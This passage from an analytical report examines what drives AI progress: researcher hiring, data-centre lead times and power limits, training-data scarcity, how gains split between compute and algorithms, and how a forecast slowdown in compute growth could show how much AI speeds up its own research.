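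### Hiring researchers

AI companies also spend money on hiring people, who improve AI, which brings in more money. This talent loop is part of the investment loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan.

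Staff numbers have grown much more slowly than revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times as high as a year earlier. One reason may be that experienced researchers are scarce, so extra money partly raises salaries instead of headcount. Epoch AI notes that Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages in 2025. Hiring a researcher from a competitor strengthens one company's talent loop at the expense of the other's, so the industry as a whole gains little.

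AI could weaken this loop by doing the researchers' work. If AI supplied 26 percent of research labour and could replace people, a company that hired 10 percent more researchers would raise total labour by 7.4 percent. If AI supplied 90 percent, the same hiring would add only 1 percent.

If people still had to choose research directions or check results, more AI labour would make each good researcher more valuable, because there would be more work to direct. Fast hiring is therefore consistent with a strong software loop. A fall in hiring would not prove that AI had replaced researchers, since companies might also hire less to save money.

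### Delays and caps

A delay makes new capacity arrive later, while a cap limits how much can arrive each year. Suppose demand for computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and a data centre takes two years to build. A company's computing power can still grow at that rate, but the company must order 6.25 times the capacity it needs today.

Companies must guess demand in advance, and longer lead times make them more likely to buy too little capacity or too much. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic had too little in April, which led to usage limits and outages for customers. Buying too much would have cut into its profits.

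Lead times differ widely. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new chips in early 2025 but only weeks to do so later that year, according to Epoch AI. The chips for Anthropic's $34.5 billion deal arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chip plants take longer; TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024.

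Developers also need a large grid connection, permits and equipment before they can run chips at a site, and Epoch AI describes sites that already have these as scarce. Anthropic's partners saved time by working with several developers at five sites at once. If the chips and equipment meant for a cancelled data centre move to another site, the cancellation only delays growth. The number of cancelled projects is therefore a poor measure of lost computing power unless one also knows where the chips went.

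So far, construction has kept up at the largest sites. Since 2024, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year), and the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months.

The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects logic chips, which do the calculations, and memory to be the tightest limits by 2030. According to an anonymous summary of his views, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, he thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts of power a year without a crisis, using gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. On this view, power shortages mostly delay growth, while the output of chip and memory plants caps it until new plants open. Over ten years, a shortage of plants also only delays growth, as long as someone is willing to build them.

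Even 20 gigawatts a year could limit growth. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a figure in the "low double-digit" range for 2027. If it had 12 gigawatts by the end of that year and then tripled them, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it would need another 24 in 2028, more than Patel expects the whole country to add. Adding 20 gigawatts every year also means that the growth rate falls, from 100 percent when the total is 20 gigawatts to 25 percent when it is 80. More efficient chips would soften the effect, since OpenAI's computing power per watt has recently grown by about a third a year.

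### Limits on data

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2024 that, if trends continued, training sets would match the entire stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Companies can also reuse text, pay experts to write more or generate data with AI, so progress can continue after this easy source of growth runs out. But paying experts may not be a lasting solution. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI systems that are better than they are.

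AI-generated data works best where a computer can check the answer. Testing a program may take seconds, so a model can learn from thousands of attempts a day. If each biology experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, a researcher can complete only 12 a year, however good the AI that designs them. Running experiments in parallel produces more data but does not shorten this sequence. AI research is closer to programming, because agents can change a training method and quickly measure the result, at least when the experiment is small.

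Economists and AI researchers disagree about how serious the shortage of high-quality data will be. Cunningham and colleagues cite three papers for the view that it could hold AI back. They also cite an opposing argument that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms get more out of the same data. If so, algorithmic progress can make up for a slow supply of new text.

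A related dispute is whether the gains credited to better algorithms came from better data. Cleaner or better-chosen training data can reduce the compute a model needs even if the algorithm stays the same, and the usual estimates count this saving as algorithmic progress. Researchers could separate the two by training both old and new designs on both old and new data. Suppose the new design trained on the new data needs one-twelfth as much compute as the old design trained on the old data. If the new data alone cuts compute by a factor of six and the new design alone cuts it by a factor of two, data accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

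If companies buy better data from human experts, the resulting gain belongs to the investment loop, but if AI generates and checks the data, the gain belongs to the software loop. AI products also collect data from their users, so adding customers can improve the next model even if the company spends nothing extra on research.

### How much came from growing inputs

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency, by a common estimate, about threefold. Together they multiply effective compute by about 15 each year. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 59 percent of this growth and efficiency for 41 percent. Until 2025, people did nearly all the research behind the efficiency gains, with fast-growing staff and more chips for experiments, so AI improving AI contributed very little to progress up to then.

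The balance had changed by late 2026, at least at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's estimates that AI made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. If so, AI accounted for 41 percent of that progress, because without it progress would have been only 59 percent as fast. Applying the same method to METR's full range gives a share of 19 to 58 percent. These figures depend on METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up.

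Even this share is not due to the software loop alone. The AI systems doing the research run on chips that customers and investors paid for, and with fewer chips the company could have run fewer of these systems. Part of AI's contribution therefore comes from the investment loop. As long as capability and computing power both grow quickly, data on the pace of progress cannot fully separate the effects of the two loops.

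### What a compute slowdown would reveal

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would help to separate them, and analysts' forecasts imply one. In the Vanguard figures, hyperscalers' spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. The table estimates the effect on the world's stock of AI computing power. It assumes that the stock tripled in 2025, that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, that the share of spending that goes to AI chips stays constant, and that no chips are retired.

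| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Growth in total AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.8-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.5-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5-fold |

Computing power keeps growing throughout, even though spending levels off after 2027. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to stall. The spending forecasts may be too low, because analysts' estimate for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

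Growth in algorithmic efficiency would be the most informative measure if growth in training compute slowed. The next table shows three possible results of a fall in compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year.

| Response of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Grows as before | 3-fold | 6-fold |
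| Speeds up enough to make up the difference | 7.5-fold | 15-fold |

The first result would suggest that past software progress depended on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply. The second would suggest that research can keep its old pace without that growth, at least for a while. The third would be strong evidence for the software loop, unless companies had also hired many more researchers. A single year of data might mislead, because researchers could still be using ideas they had tested when chips were plentiful.

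The cause of the slowdown would matter too. If revenue or share prices fell, companies would probably cut staff and chip orders together, and it would be hard to tell which cut had slowed research. A shortage of memory chips would be a better test, because companies would still have the money to keep their researchers.
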